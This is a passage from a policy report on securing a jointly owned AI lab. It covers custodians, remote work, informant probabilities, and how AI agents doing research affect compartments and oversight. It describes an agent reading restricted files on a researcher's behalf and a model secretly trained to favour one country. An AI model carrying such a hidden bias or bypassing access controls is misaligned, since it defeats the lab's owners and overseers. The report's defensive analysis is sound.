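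The design above is meant to limit the damage by putting the strictest rules on only 40 of the 200 people. The 100 researchers would live under conditions closer to those at a careful company, and could later take a job at another firm in a member country. The lab would have to find ten good custodians, which is much easier than persuading a whole research community to live under the same rules. If it could not find ten, that would be a reason not to build models that need them.

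CFG argued in an earlier report for a single hub for talent, while the MAGIC proposal held that researchers would not all need to move to one site. Remote work would widen the choice of candidates but make it easier for an impostor to get hired. The lab could allow it for staff working on applications and require everyone else to work on site.

### When AI does more of the research

All these numbers are based on the assumption that people do most of the work. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate does not measure how many people the company needed, but if the trend continues, a lab could probably do the same research with a smaller staff.

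Suppose the 200 people became 40, each supervising AI agents across the whole project. If each person still had a 0.5 per cent chance of being an informant, the chance that at least one informant could reach everything would be about 18 per cent. That is far lower than the 63 per cent for 200 people with full access, but higher than the 5 per cent for a central group of ten. The lab could vet 40 people more thoroughly and pay them better, but each would be harder to refuse or dismiss, as Groves found with Oppenheimer.

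Compartments would weaken unless they also applied to AI agents. A researcher who isn't allowed to open the chemistry tests could ask an agent to summarize everything relevant to a project, and the agent might read them for her. An agent should have no more access than the person instructing it, and the lab should record every file the agent opens. Fewer colleagues would also be around to notice someone asking odd questions. AI systems could monitor the records instead, but the lab would then need people from more than one state to set up and check those systems.

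The most valuable target might also change. If a model does much of the work on its successor, someone who secretly trained it to favour one country could influence every later model without copying a file. The two-person rule should therefore cover any change to the systems that do the research, and a third custodian should test the result. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a board limit what such systems may do on their own, and that oversight increase as they speed up the research. In a lab with five owners, those limits would also have to specify whose nationals may instruct the systems.
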